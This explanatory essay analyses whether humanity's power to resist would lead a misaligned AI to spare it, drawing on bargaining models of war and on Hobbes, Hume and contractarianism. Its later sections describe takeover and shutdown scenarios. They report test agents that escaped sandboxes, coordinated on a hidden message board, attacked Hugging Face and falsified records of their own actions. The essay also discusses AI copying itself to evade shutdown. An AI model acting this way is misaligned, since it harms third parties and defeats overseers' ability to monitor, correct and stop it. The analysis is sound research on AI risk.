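# Human power to resist as a reason for an AI to spare humanity

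## What does it mean to say that humanity's safety rests on its power to resist?

If AI systems took over the running of the economy, the power grid and the armed forces, people would probably not become helpless immediately. For some time they could still shut machines down, sabotage infrastructure or destroy the hardware the systems run on. The argument from resistance holds that this capacity to do damage would keep people alive during that period. On this view, an AI with no concern for human welfare would leave people alone only as long as it would lose more than it gained by attacking them. The argument connects a recent question about machines to an old one in political philosophy, whether the strong have any reason to restrain themselves towards those who cannot hurt them.

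### Misalignment, compute and handover

A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with those of the people it affects. An AI has a "goal" in this sense if it reliably picks actions that lead towards some outcomes rather than others, whether or not it has feelings. Developers train an AI rather than writing out its goals line by line. They adjust a vast number of internal settings until its behaviour scores well on the measures they have chosen, and a system can score well while pursuing something they never intended. An AI can be misaligned without malice. One whose only goal was to prove theorems, for example, would have a use for the land and electricity that people need.

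Conflicting goals alone do not make an AI dangerous. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, add two conditions: strategic reasoning, which is planning that takes account of how others will respond, and moderate power. The power must be moderate because a very weak AI cannot threaten people and an overwhelmingly strong one has nothing to fear from them. The bargaining window is the period, possibly a short one, when AI is strong enough that people need to bargain with it but people are still strong enough to give it a reason to bargain.

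Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. An AI is software, so it is easy to copy, but every copy needs a physical machine with electricity and cooling. This dependence is a large part of why people could hurt an AI. A saboteur who cannot reach the software itself can still attack the building that houses it or the power line that feeds the building.

The handover is the period in which effective control of the economy, infrastructure and armed force passes from people to AI systems. People could give up control voluntarily. A company might let an AI handle its purchasing, later its hiring and eventually its strategy, while a government gradually hands over its power grid and drones. AI systems could also seize control. Either way, the handover would probably be uneven, and people might lose effective control of the financial markets years before they lost control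 of the railways.

### The argument in steps

The argument from resistance runs as follows, for an AI that reasons strategically and has goals of its own.

1. The AI gives human lives no weight of their own.
2. Sparing people costs the AI something.
3. The AI therefore spares people only if harming them would cost it more.
4. The cost of harming people comes only from their resistance.
5. As AI grows stronger, human resistance can do it less damage.
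6. The AI's reason to spare people therefore weakens as AI grows stronger, and disappears once the damage people could do falls below the cost of sparing them.

Step 1 supposes that an AI gives human lives no weight. An opponent can reject this, because it is an empirical claim about a system that does not yet exist, and developers are trying to build an AI that values human lives. An AI that learned from human writing and was rewarded in training for helping people might have some concern for them, and even slight concern would be enough if sparing them required little effort or few resources.

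How much an AI would give up by sparing humanity is also an empirical question. At the density of Bangladesh, roughly 1,300 people per square kilometre, eight billion people would occupy about 6 million square kilometres, or 4 per cent of the Earth's land, not counting farmland. They would also need breathable air and a climate they could farm in, which might limit how much heat and pollution the AI's industry could give off. So the amount given up in step 2 is almost certainly above zero. It might be considerable for an AI confined to the Earth but negligible for one with the resources of the solar system.

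Step 3 is an inference. Its "only if" makes costly resistance necessary for safety but not sufficient, because an AI might respond to dangerous people by disarming or killing them while it could. Salib and Goldstein think this is the likely outcome under present law. They model the relationship between people and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

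Most of the disagreement concerns step 4, the claim that human resistance is the *only* drawback, for an AI, of killing people. If an AI depended on a power station whose crew were too loyal or too frightened ever to strike, it would still lose its electricity by killing them. Their usefulness would protect them even though they would never resist. The step also leaves out any reason to spare people other than fear or need, such as a promise or the disapproval of other AIs. Anyone who defends the argument as it stands has to show that all of these reasons would be absent or too weak to matter.

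The claim that people could do less and less damage to an AI as it grows stronger (step 5) is also empirical. It is plausible over the long run but need not hold at every moment. An AI that has just built a hundred data centres has more for saboteurs to destroy, and until it can guard or replace those data centres, its growth gives people more leverage.

The conclusion needs one qualification even if every premise is true. It depends on how much an AI would lose by sparing people and how much it would lose to their resistance, and both amounts can change. Suppose the AI would lose 2 units of whatever it values by sparing people and 10 if they resisted, so it spares them. If resistance could take only 1 unit while sparing people still took 2, the AI would no longer have this reason to spare them. But if the AI had meanwhile found most of what it needs elsewhere, so that sparing people took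 only 0.5, even that weak resistance would be enough. Human safety therefore depends on whether the potential loss from resistance falls faster than the loss from sparing people, which we can't tell just from knowing that AI is growing stronger.

### What an AI might concede, and what people might threaten

Sparing humanity here means leaving people alive, which is the least an AI could concede. An AI that fed and housed people on a reserve they could not leave would have spared them without leaving them free. Freedom is a further concession. People would have it if, for example, they lived in a town run by a council they chose and could travel where they liked. A share of resources is separate from freedom. An AI might guarantee people a tenth of the world's electricity to use as they see fit, or it might leave them free on land too poor to support them.

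An AI would give up more by granting some of these concessions than others, so a threat strong enough to secure life may be far too weak to secure the rest. Free people can organise, build weapons and learn where the data centres are, so an AI that grants them freedom also leaves them the means to threaten it. An AI that granted only life could take those means away. The people on the reserve would then have lost the leverage that won them their lives, and their survival would depend on the AI still finding that it took few resources to keep them alive.

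Leverage is what one side can credibly make the other lose. People might destroy something, such as the substation that supplies a data centre. They might withhold something, as technicians would if they refused to service the machines in a chip factory. Or they might obstruct something, as farmers would if they blocked the only road to a new mine. A strike gives people no leverage once robots can do the strikers' work, but a bomb might still be effective. A blockade mainly delays the AI, which matters a great deal if it is racing rivals and perhaps very little if it has none. In every case the threat has to be believable. If the technicians would starve within a week of the factory's closing, the AI may reasonably doubt that they would walk out. The bargaining model of war describes how a credible threat leads to a concession, and *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2024) applies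 that model to AI.

### Justice between unequals

The oldest well-known statement of the idea comes from the Peloponnesian War. In 416 BC Athens sent thirty-eight ships and some 3,400 soldiers against Melos, a Spartan island colony that had tried to stay neutral. The Athenian historian Thucydides presents the negotiation that followed as a dialogue he composed himself. His Athenians refuse to discuss fairness, saying that right "is only in question between equals in power". They add that their subjects believe any state that stays independent does so because it is strong, and that Athens doesn't attack it because Athens is afraid. Leaving Melos alone would harm Athens even if the Melians never fought, because other islands would take it as a sign of weakness.

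So far this is close to the argument from resistance, but the Athenians also make an offer. Melos may keep its land if it becomes a tribute-paying ally, and Athens "should gain by not destroying" it. In the terms used above, the Athenians offer life and a share of resources but not freedom, and they offer this to people whose resistance they hold in contempt. They do so partly for the tribute and partly to avoid trouble. The Melians decline, hoping for help from Sparta and the gods. They raid the siege lines, kill some of the besiegers and bring in grain, but surrender after reinforcements arrive from Athens and some people inside the city betray it. The Athenians kill all the grown men they capture and sell the women and children as slaves.

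The episode counts against step 4, since the Athenians had a reason to spare the Melians that did not come from fear of them. It also shows that weak resistance can turn out very badly. But it does not show that submission would have been safe, because only self-interest would have held the Athenians to their offer.

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), begins from the opposite condition. He claims in chapter 13 that people are roughly equal, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He thinks that without a government this shared vulnerability leads to war. Equal ability gives everyone an equal hope of getting what they want, people who want the same thing become enemies, and the safest course for each is "anticipation", which means overpowering others before they can attack. Fear of death eventually inclines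 people towards peace, and they make agreements, but he writes in chapter 14 that agreements bind only through "fear of some evil consequence upon the rupture".

Hobbes gives the argument from resistance its central mechanism, which is that the strong keep agreements with those who can hurt them. He also raises a serious objection to it, since others' power to hurt them also gives the strong a motive to strike first. Moreover, his premise is about human bodies. The strongest man can be killed in his bed because he has one body and has to sleep. An AI with copies in forty data centres has neither weakness, and destroying one copy might achieve very little. Whether people and AIs are ever equal in Hobbes's sense therefore depends on facts about hardware.

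A century later David Hume considered the case in which that equality is missing. In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argues that the rules of justice, by which he chiefly means rules of property, exist because they are useful. He tests this by imagining conditions in which they would be useless. Where everything is abundant, nobody needs property, and in a famine or a shipwreck people take what they need to survive. He then imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak that they are "incapable of all resistance" and could never make us feel their resentment. Hume says the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." Baier, in *Hume on Resentment* (1980), points out that this adds a modified Hobbesian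 condition to the two in Hume's earlier *Treatise*, moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness. Justice now also requires a rough equality, measured by the power to make resentment felt.

If people were Hume's weak creatures and AI systems were "us", Hume would agree with the argument from resistance that people would lose their property and enforceable claims when they lost the power to resist. He would not agree that they would lose all protection, because he thinks the weak have a claim to gentle treatment that does not depend on force. But that claim takes effect only through the compassion of the stronger party, which he calls the only check on its will, and the AI in step 1 has no compassion. People might still be owed gentle treatment by such an AI, in the sense that a decent observer would condemn harsh treatment, but they would have no reason to expect it.

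Hume writes that Europeans' superiority over the native peoples of the Americas tempted them to throw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". But he also says that, although men have the physical strength to keep women in subjection, women are commonly able to "break the confederacy" of men by charm and social skill, and so share in the rights of society. The explanation is condescending, but it suggests that a weaker party may gain by dividing the stronger one, a kind of power that Hobbes's plots and alliances leave out.

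The modern descendant of this tradition is contractarianism, the theory that moral rules get their authority from agreement among self-interested people. Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) gives the best-known version. Gauthier argues that people end up worse off than they need to be when they all pursue their own interests without restraint, so it is rational for each to accept constraints if others do too. They would agree on terms that keep the largest relative concession by any party as small as possible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains, he requires them to bargain from a starting point that nobody has reached by making others worse off, a condition he adapts from John Locke. This rules out bargaining from whatever one can take by force, as the Athenians did with their fleet in the harbour.

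The condition does not help those with whom the strong have no reason to bargain. According to the encyclopedia, a party to the contract must be able to contribute something or at least threaten to destabilise society, which may exclude severely disabled people and animals. Many philosophers regard this as a decisive objection to the theory as an account of morality. It has less force against the argument from resistance, which predicts what an indifferent AI would do without claiming that the AI would be right to do it. The motives of Gauthier's contractors are more relevant to that argument. They fear what others might do to them and also hope to gain from cooperation, but step 4 includes only the fear.

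Contractarians have also looked for ways to extend moral protection to the powerless. Andrew Cohen proposes that they can gain it through a third party. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration of his proposal, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she recognises duties to his dog. The dog can neither threaten Jane nor offer her anything, but it is protected because someone she wants to deal with cares about it. People who had lost all leverage might survive in a similar way if an AI that cared about them were strong enough for other AIs to want its cooperation. Their protection would have the limits that Julia Tanner points out in her reply to Cohen. It would last only while that AI went on caring about them, and it might give way whenever it conflicted with something the AI wanted more.

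## How does the power to inflict costs become a reason to be spared?

An AI that expected to beat people anyway might accept losing a few data centres. The bargaining model of war, which political scientists developed to explain conflicts between states, offers a way to work out when the damage people could do would make peace the better choice for the AI.

War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so both would have done better to agree on the final outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that any explanation of war between rational states must identify what stopped them from making such an agreement. Showing that each had something to gain by fighting isn't enough.

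His example is two people who can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, an average of $50 minus the $20 cost. Neither should accept less than $30, but any split that gives each person between $31 and $69 is better for both than a fight. Both can gain from a deal because fighting would waste $40 in total.

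### Chances, losses and the maximum concession

Goldstein applies this reasoning to AI and humanity, using a version of the model in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). The two sides dispute resources with a total value of 1. If they fight, the winner takes whatever is left. Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning and *d* the fraction of the resources that fighting destroys. The AI has a chance *p* of getting 1 − *d* and otherwise gets nothing, so war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the AI and, likewise, (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to humanity.

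The AI will accept peace if its share is at least *p*(1 − *d*). Its maximum concession, the largest share it would leave to people rather than fight, is therefore 1 − *p*(1 − *d*). People will accept peace if they keep at least (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Both sides therefore accept peace when the AI's share is between *p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). This range is *d* wide, so an acceptable deal exists as long as fighting would destroy something.

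Goldstein's text mistakenly gives the upper limit of the range as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which is what people expect to get from war. If *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2, both of his limits equal 0.4, which would leave only one possible deal. The correct range is 0.4 to 0.6.

| AI's chance of winning (*p*) | Fraction destroyed (*d*) | Value of war to the AI | AI's maximum concession | Least people would accept |
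|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | about 0.998 | about 0.002 | about 0.001 |

An AI with an even chance of winning a destructive war would leave people up to three-fifths of all resources. If it had a 90 per cent chance of winning and a tenth of the resources were at risk, it would leave them less than a fifth. If it were 99.9 per cent sure of winning and expected to lose a thousandth of the resources, it would leave them only about 0.2 per cent.

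The maximum concession can also be written as (1 − *p*) + *pd*, where 1 − *p* is the AI's chance of losing and *pd* reflects the damage it would suffer while winning. When *p* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.1, these terms are 0.10 and 0.09. If the AI were certain to win, the first term would be zero but the second would equal *d*, so people with no hope of victory could still have leverage. If they could ruin 5 per cent of the resources before losing, they could get up to 5 per cent for not doing so.

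Goldstein's single figure for destruction doesn't separate the AI's losses from humanity's. Fearon gives each side its own cost of war, so the AI's maximum concession is 1 − *p* plus the AI's own cost. Human losses reduce what people would settle for but don't raise that maximum. The prospect of a war that killed billions of people but left every data centre running would therefore give people no leverage over an AI indifferent to human deaths. Fearon also measures each side's costs relative to what it could gain by winning. An AI that already had most of what it wanted would be easier to deter, because even slight damage would be large compared with what it could gain.

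People might get much less than the maximum concession. In Powell's example, one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and keeps everything that peace saves. If people made the offer when *p* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.1, they would offer the AI 0.81 and keep 0.19. If the AI made the offer, people would get 0.09. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, describe how a country can strengthen its position by sending soldiers into disputed territory, so that its opponent has to accept the new situation or fight. An AI might do something similar by copying itself into most of the world's large data centres before negotiations began. The tactic is risky because if both sides commit themselves to incompatible demands, they can end up in a war that neither wanted.

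### How little leverage would life require?

A maximum concession of 0.002 may be more than enough to keep people alive. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI would give up one ten-thousandth of what it wants by sparing humanity. Its maximum concession is twenty times as large, so it would rather spare people than fight them, although it is 99.9 per cent sure of winning. Even an AI that was certain to win would spare them if it expected to lose more than a ten-thousandth of the resources in the fighting.

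In this model, a little leverage could save people's lives without securing their freedom or a fair share of resources. Suppose leaving people free would take another 1 per cent of what the AI wants, and giving them a decent share of the world's electricity would take 10 per cent. An AI with a maximum concession of 0.002, or 0.2 per cent, would grant neither. An AI with a maximum of 0.19 could grant life, freedom and the electricity together and still do better than by fighting.

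Whether a share of 0.002 would be enough to keep everyone alive depends on what the two sides are dividing. If it is the Earth's land, humans would get about 300,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Italy. At the density of Bangladesh, that would hold about 390 million people, not counting farmland. The AI would then have a reason to spare some people but not all eight billion. If the two sides are also dividing the rest of the solar system, the same share might easily provide room for everyone.

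Goldstein thinks that strategic models stop applying when one side is dramatically stronger, as when a person steps on an anthill. The arithmetic only partly supports this. The maximum concession shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches 1 and *d* approaches 0, but it stays positive as long as people can do any damage, and it only has to exceed what the AI would give up by granting their request. People, unlike ants, can also understand an offer, so the comparison is a little unfair. But negotiating and checking that the other side is keeping its word both take effort. If dealing with people took more than 0.002 of the AI's resources, it would do better to fight.

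### What the model leaves out

Baliga and Sjöström list the simplifications in the basic model. Each side is a single actor with no misperceptions, the resource is perfectly divisible, neither side has to choose between spending on arms and spending on other things, and war is one costly lottery that settles everything.

Humanity is not a single actor, and nobody could sign a treaty for all eight billion people. An AI might make a deal with the governments that have nuclear weapons and ignore everyone else. An outcome that is good for "humanity" in the model could then be good only for the people with the most dangerous weapons. The AI might also make a deal for peace and find that a few thousand saboteurs kept attacking, which would give it less reason to make another.

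The model also assumes that half the resources are worth half as much to the AI as all of them. This would be false if the AI needed at least 0.9 of the resources to achieve its goal. Such an AI would give up whatever it didn't need, but no more. If *p* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.1, it would refuse to give up 0.19, because it would then be sure to fail. It would still prefer giving up 0.1 to fighting, because the deal would guarantee success, while war would give it only a 90 per cent chance.

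Human attitudes to risk matter too. Fearon notes that the range of possible deals widens when the parties dislike risk. This leaves more room for agreement, but possibly on worse terms for people. If defeat could mean extinction, they might accept much less than (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to avoid that risk, and an AI that knew this could offer them less.

Peace also has running costs, because an AI that left people able to attack its power lines would have to guard those lines every year or build spare ones. Powell shows that a state may prefer war if deterring an enemy indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat.

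The model also fixes *p* and *d* at one moment and assumes that the deal will last, although *p* might rise later and the AI might then break it. Like step 4 of the argument from resistance, the model leaves out people's usefulness.

### Holding the power to hurt in reserve

People's leverage comes from damage they have not yet done. The economist Thomas Schelling explains this by distinguishing brute force from coercion in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). An army can take a hill by brute force, whatever the defenders want, or coerce them into choosing to leave. Brute force works when someone uses it, whereas the power to hurt "is most successful when held in reserve". Saboteurs, for example, can offer to spare a substation only if they haven't already blown it up.

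Schelling points out that a threat has to come with an assurance that the victim can avoid the harm by complying. In the same way, an AI would gain nothing by sparing people who were going to attack the data centres whatever it did. People would also have to know what the AI valued, which might be its electricity supply rather than any one copy of itself.

Schelling adds that a threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle, such as an empty car rolling downhill, because there is no driver to see the danger and swerve. An AI that reasons strategically is more like a driver and could respond to the threat. If a machine pursued its goal without considering how people would react, they would have to stop it by force.

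Schelling accepts that people who hold power in reserve often have to do some harm to show that they could do more. Destroying one substation might convince an AI that forty others were at risk. But it would also show the AI how the attack worked, which might make the other forty harder to attack.

Schelling also observes that opposing strengths can cancel each other out, but opposing abilities to hurt do not. The ability to kill millions of people would not in itself protect an AI's hardware. For most of history, though, an army had to win before it could do the most harm to the enemy's population, so the losing side could seldom threaten much. Schelling thinks nuclear weapons changed this by letting a country do enormous damage without first winning. People who expected to lose to an AI would likewise need a way to hurt it without first defeating it.

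The AI would also have to believe that people would carry out their threats. In *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book, Schelling writes that some threats are inherently persuasive and others are bound to look like bluffs. Nobody thought Churchill had to work out whether it was good policy for the British to fight on their own beaches, but Britain could have decided not to go to war over Poland. An AI might well believe that people facing extermination would wreck the power grid they lived on, since they would have little left to lose. It would have much less reason to believe they would do so because it had cut their share of the electricity from 10 per cent to 8. Threats to defend life are therefore more believable than threats to defend a good standard of living, and being allowed to live is probably also a smaller demand to make of the AI.

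A side that has already lost a war can still bargain with its power to do damage by offering to surrender. Paul Kecskemeti's *Strategic surrender* (1958), a RAND Corporation study, examines the four major surrenders of the Second World War. It treats the loser's remaining capacity to fight as an asset that the loser trades away by surrendering. In Military Wiki's summary, the victor reaches its objective without having to fight a last battle, and the loser avoids a final round of fighting that would be a rout. In the terms of the model, *p* is already close to 1 and the loser is offering to spare the victor *d*.

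France's surrender in 1940 shows both the value and the limits of a defeated side's remaining power to resist. The armistice left a French government under Marshal Pétain in charge of the south of the country, and Germany did not have to fight for France's colonies or its fleet. But *Concluding a War*, a review of Kecskemeti's book, judges that the surrender amounted to total defeat and that only the Allies' eventual victory saved France from the consequences. German troops occupied the south in November 1942. People who handed over their nuclear weapons and their means of shutting down an AI to that AI would be in a similar position.

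### Would a settlement leave people better off?

Matthew Barnett, of the AI company Mechanize, uses the bargaining model to argue that a misaligned AI would probably settle with people rather than fight them. Fighting typically leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would, so rational parties should negotiate. He attributes wars between rational parties to three causes: uncertainty about the opponent's strength, goods they cannot divide, and commitment problems, in which one side cannot trust the other to keep a deal that both would prefer to fighting. He sees no good reason to expect any of these between people and advanced AI. He does not think peace is guaranteed, and puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5 per cent if transformative AI arrives this century. He also thinks people might live well on a very small share of a much richer world.

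Even if all of Barnett's reasoning about war is correct, the settlement could still be bad for people. Each side compares a deal with what it would get by fighting, not with what it has now. People now control nearly all the resources. If *p* were 0.9 and *d* were 0.1, a settlement would leave them with between 9% and 19%. They would be right to prefer this to war, but they would still lose more than four-fifths of what they had.

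The AI might also lose little by attacking. A pathogen or the destruction of the food supply could kill most people without damaging any chips, so *d*, as the AI counted it, might be very small. People would need a lot to go on living as they do now. Farming alone takes up about a third of the world's land. If the two sides were dividing land, an AI with a maximum concession of 0.19 would not let people keep all of that farmland.

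Barnett could answer that growth would make up for this, because a small share of a huge economy can be worth more than all of a small one. That is possible in the long run, but an AI that wanted to grow quickly would value land and energy most at the beginning, when people could least do without them. So his argument is a better reason to expect people to survive than to expect them to prosper. Its weakest assumption seems to be that both sides would know roughly who would win.

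### Disagreement about who would win

So far both sides have used the same value of *p*. If each is confident of winning, there may be no deal that both prefer to war. In Fearon's example, two people who were both certain of victory would each value the fight at $80, and they can't both have $80 out of $100.

The more a war would destroy, the more the two sides can disagree about who would win and still have a possible deal. Suppose war would destroy a fraction *d* of the resources, the AI puts its own chance of winning at *p*ₐ, and people put the AI's chance at *p*ₕ. The AI wants at least *p*ₐ(1 − *d*) of the resources, and people want at least (1 − *p*ₕ)(1 − *d*). No deal is possible if these add up to more than 1, which happens when *p*ₐ − *p*ₕ is greater than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, a deal is possible as long as the AI's estimate exceeds people's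 by no more than 0.25. The limit falls to about 0.11 if war would destroy a tenth, and to about 0.001 if it would destroy a thousandth.

This is a problem for people with little leverage. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 99.9 per cent, people put the AI's chance at 99 per cent, and a thousandth of the resources is at risk. The AI would want about 0.998 of the resources and people would want about 0.01, which adds up to more than the total. They would fight even though their estimates differ by less than one percentage point. In practice, people would probably not hold out for 0.01 if the alternative were a 99 per cent chance of extinction, so a deal for bare survival would be less fragile than this calculation suggests.

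The greater danger is that people would be far too confident. Goldstein expects many of them to keep seeing AIs as docile servants, and therefore to feel certain of winning and see nothing to bargain with. If war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources, these people would accept no less than 80 per cent of the total. The AI would agree only if it thought its own chance of winning was 25 per cent or less.

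Fearon asks how rational opponents could disagree like this, since two rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. At least one of them must know something the other doesn't. They could in principle tell each other, but each has a motive to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, and sometimes a motive to hide it. In one of Fearon's examples, the war between Japan and Russia in 1904, many Russians held the Japanese army in contempt, possibly because Japan had deliberately concealed its strength, while the British, Japan's allies, had a better idea of what it could do. People with a secret way to shut down a data centre would face the same difficulty, since proving to the AI that it worked would give the AI a chance to block it.

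Even people who knew how uncertain they were might rationally risk war. Suppose *d* is 0.1 and people think the AI's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. If they offer the AI a share of 0.81, it will accept either way and they will keep 0.19. If they offer 0.45, a weak AI will accept and leave them 0.55, but a strong one will fight and leave them an expected 0.09. The lower offer leaves them 0.32 on average, so people who cared only about their expected share would make it and accept a 50 per cent chance of war. Powell describes this as a trade-off between risk and return. People who cared mainly about staying alive should make the higher offer.

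Baliga and Sjöström explain that when the parties have private information about their military strength, no mediator or bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even if a treaty would bind both sides. A strong party needs a large share to stay peaceful, and a weak one will claim to be strong to get the same share unless lying carries some risk of war. Uncertainty about how much each side would mind the damage from war is easier to handle. If both knew that the AI had a 90 per cent chance of winning, a mediator could propose giving it 90 per cent of what was in dispute and people 10 per cent, and each side would prefer that to fighting, however much or little it minded the damage.

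Unfortunately, strength would be hard to judge. Developers measure an AI's abilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and Goldstein points out that nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. States can study their rivals' past campaigns and count their tanks, but there has never been a war between people and AI. Much of the fighting might take place on computer networks, where there is little experience to learn from. A biological weapon that would devastate people might also have no effect on a machine.

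The difficulty is greater because developers have limited insight into how a trained AI system would pursue its goals, and one that behaved predictably in tests might do something surprising elsewhere. This uncertainty would not lead to war if both sides shared it and arrived at the same estimate. But Goldstein thinks an AI might analyse the evidence so differently from people that their predictions would diverge even if neither side bluffed.

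He proposes better tests of the abilities that matter in a conflict, war games involving AI systems, and research into how those systems work. These should make disagreement about *p* less likely. But Powell warns against assuming that well-informed opponents will always reach an agreement. Britain made concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while it was unsure how much he wanted, and became less willing to satisfy him as his aims grew clearer. People who learned exactly how strong an AI was and what it wanted might also prefer to fight.

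## Could people switch off, cut off or destroy a hostile AI?

In the bargaining model, people who expect to lose a war with an AI still have leverage if they could do it enough damage first and it believes they would. Their options range from a company shutting down its own AI software to a government exploding nuclear weapons in space. A company can shut down its software with little harm to other people, but only on machines it controls. Measures that might affect copies elsewhere would also disrupt hospitals, banks and power supplies.

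The speeds in this table are rough, and they assume that somebody has already detected the AI and decided to act.

| Means | Who could do it | How fast | Effect on copies elsewhere | What people would lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the system | The company that operates it | Minutes | None | That system's services |
| Cutting a site's power or network | The site's owner, its suppliers, or a government that can give them orders | Minutes to days | None | Everything else the site hosts |
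| Destroying data centres | Armed forces or saboteurs | Hours to days | None, except at the sites they hit | Costly hardware, perhaps lives, and peace if the site is abroad |
| Shutting down the internet | Network companies and governments in many countries | Hours to days, if they all cooperate | Isolates copies but leaves them running | Communications, payments and many public services |
| Electromagnetic pulse | A state with nuclear weapons | Minutes for one explosion, longer for many | Uncertain | Electricity over a wide area, and possibly a nuclear war |
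| Other AI systems | AI developers and governments | Fast, if they have built the systems in advance | Possibly deletes them | Computing capacity, and perhaps control of the new AI |

### Stopping a system from inside the company

An AI model consists of weights, the internal settings that training adjusts, and it does nothing until a computer runs them. The company that operates the computers can end the running programs, cancel the AI's passwords and block access to the weights. This would completely disable an AI that existed only on those computers, but it might barely affect one that had copied its weights to machines elsewhere, or whose weights a thief had copied. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments strengthen the security of model weights, which would help to keep every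 copy within the operator's reach.

The operator also has to notice that something is wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, on computers that should have had no internet access. Some of them reached the internet anyway and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

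METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to examine the records at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators had to rely heavily on AI to read the enormous transcripts, so some of their more detailed findings are less certain than these totals.

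The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it independently. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know which model was involved. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring picked up unusual activity inside its own network. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company connected this activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, and announced its involvement the next day. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made the connection when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been.

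An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, and by late May one of OpenAI's teams had seen both the messages and some unauthorised internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise that the message board existed. Their repairs happened to erase it, but the agents had built another by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI did not begin stopping the tests until a week later.

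This is good evidence that a company can fail to notice what its own systems are doing, even when it owns the hardware and keeps the logs. It is weaker evidence about a hostile AI that is trying to survive, because these agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring them. OpenAI also ran these tests without some of the monitoring it uses elsewhere. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But it made that estimate with hindsight, and an AI trying to stay hidden might tamper with the evidence. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, although only on a small scale.

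Once OpenAI knew what was happening, it had no trouble stopping it. It began stopping the tests on the day of the alert and later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, on the latest models it intended to release. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI reports significant costs and delays to its research, but the incident did not interrupt its products, so its customers lost very little. A company would find it much harder to switch off a model that millions of people were using at work.

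### Cutting the power or destroying the building

If the operator refused to stop its AI, or could no longer do so, the electricity company could disconnect the data centre and network providers could stop carrying its traffic. Large data centres have batteries and generators, so a power cut might not stop the computers until the fuel ran out. Everything else running in the building would stop too, which might include a hospital's records or a bank's payment system.

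How much an AI would lose depends on how concentrated its compute is. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together, and the largest AI data centres draw hundreds of megawatts, as much as a city. They need their own substations and cooling plants and take years to build, so they would be almost impossible to hide. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, and many smaller data centres have enough.

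Suppose ten sites contained half of an AI's compute and 5,000 smaller sites contained the other half. Destroying the ten large sites would halve the AI's compute and might leave it unable to train a successor for years, but copies could still run at the other 5,000. Although the attack would not eliminate the AI, the threat of it would give people a lot of bargaining power.

An article in Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres at once, and that an AI trying to avoid shutdown would quickly copy itself to any other servers it had access to. People trying to shut it down would therefore need to know where every copy was and stop them all at nearly the same time, since an AI that detected a shutdown at one site could move to another.

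A battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, in September 2025 gives some idea of how much the loss of one building can matter. It took down more than 600 government systems, many of them for weeks, and civil servants permanently lost files on a shared drive that had no backup. An AI would presumably be more careful with its own weights, which it could store in many places even if it had nowhere to run them. Losing data centres would still cause it to lose computing capacity and time, and people could increase both losses by attacking the factories that make replacement chips.

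Cutting a data centre's power has an advantage over bombing it because people can turn the power back on. A government could disconnect the site, state its terms and reconnect it when the AI complied. Bombing might also kill workers, and could start a war if the data centre was in another country.

### Shutting down the internet

Copies of an AI in different places must be able to communicate to coordinate and spread further. Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) considers whether the United States could stop them by shutting down the internet, using electromagnetic pulses or deploying specialised AI tools. Vermeer chose these measures because the United States might be able to take them alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He left out attacks on power stations and computing sites, which he judged hard to carry out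 on a global scale.

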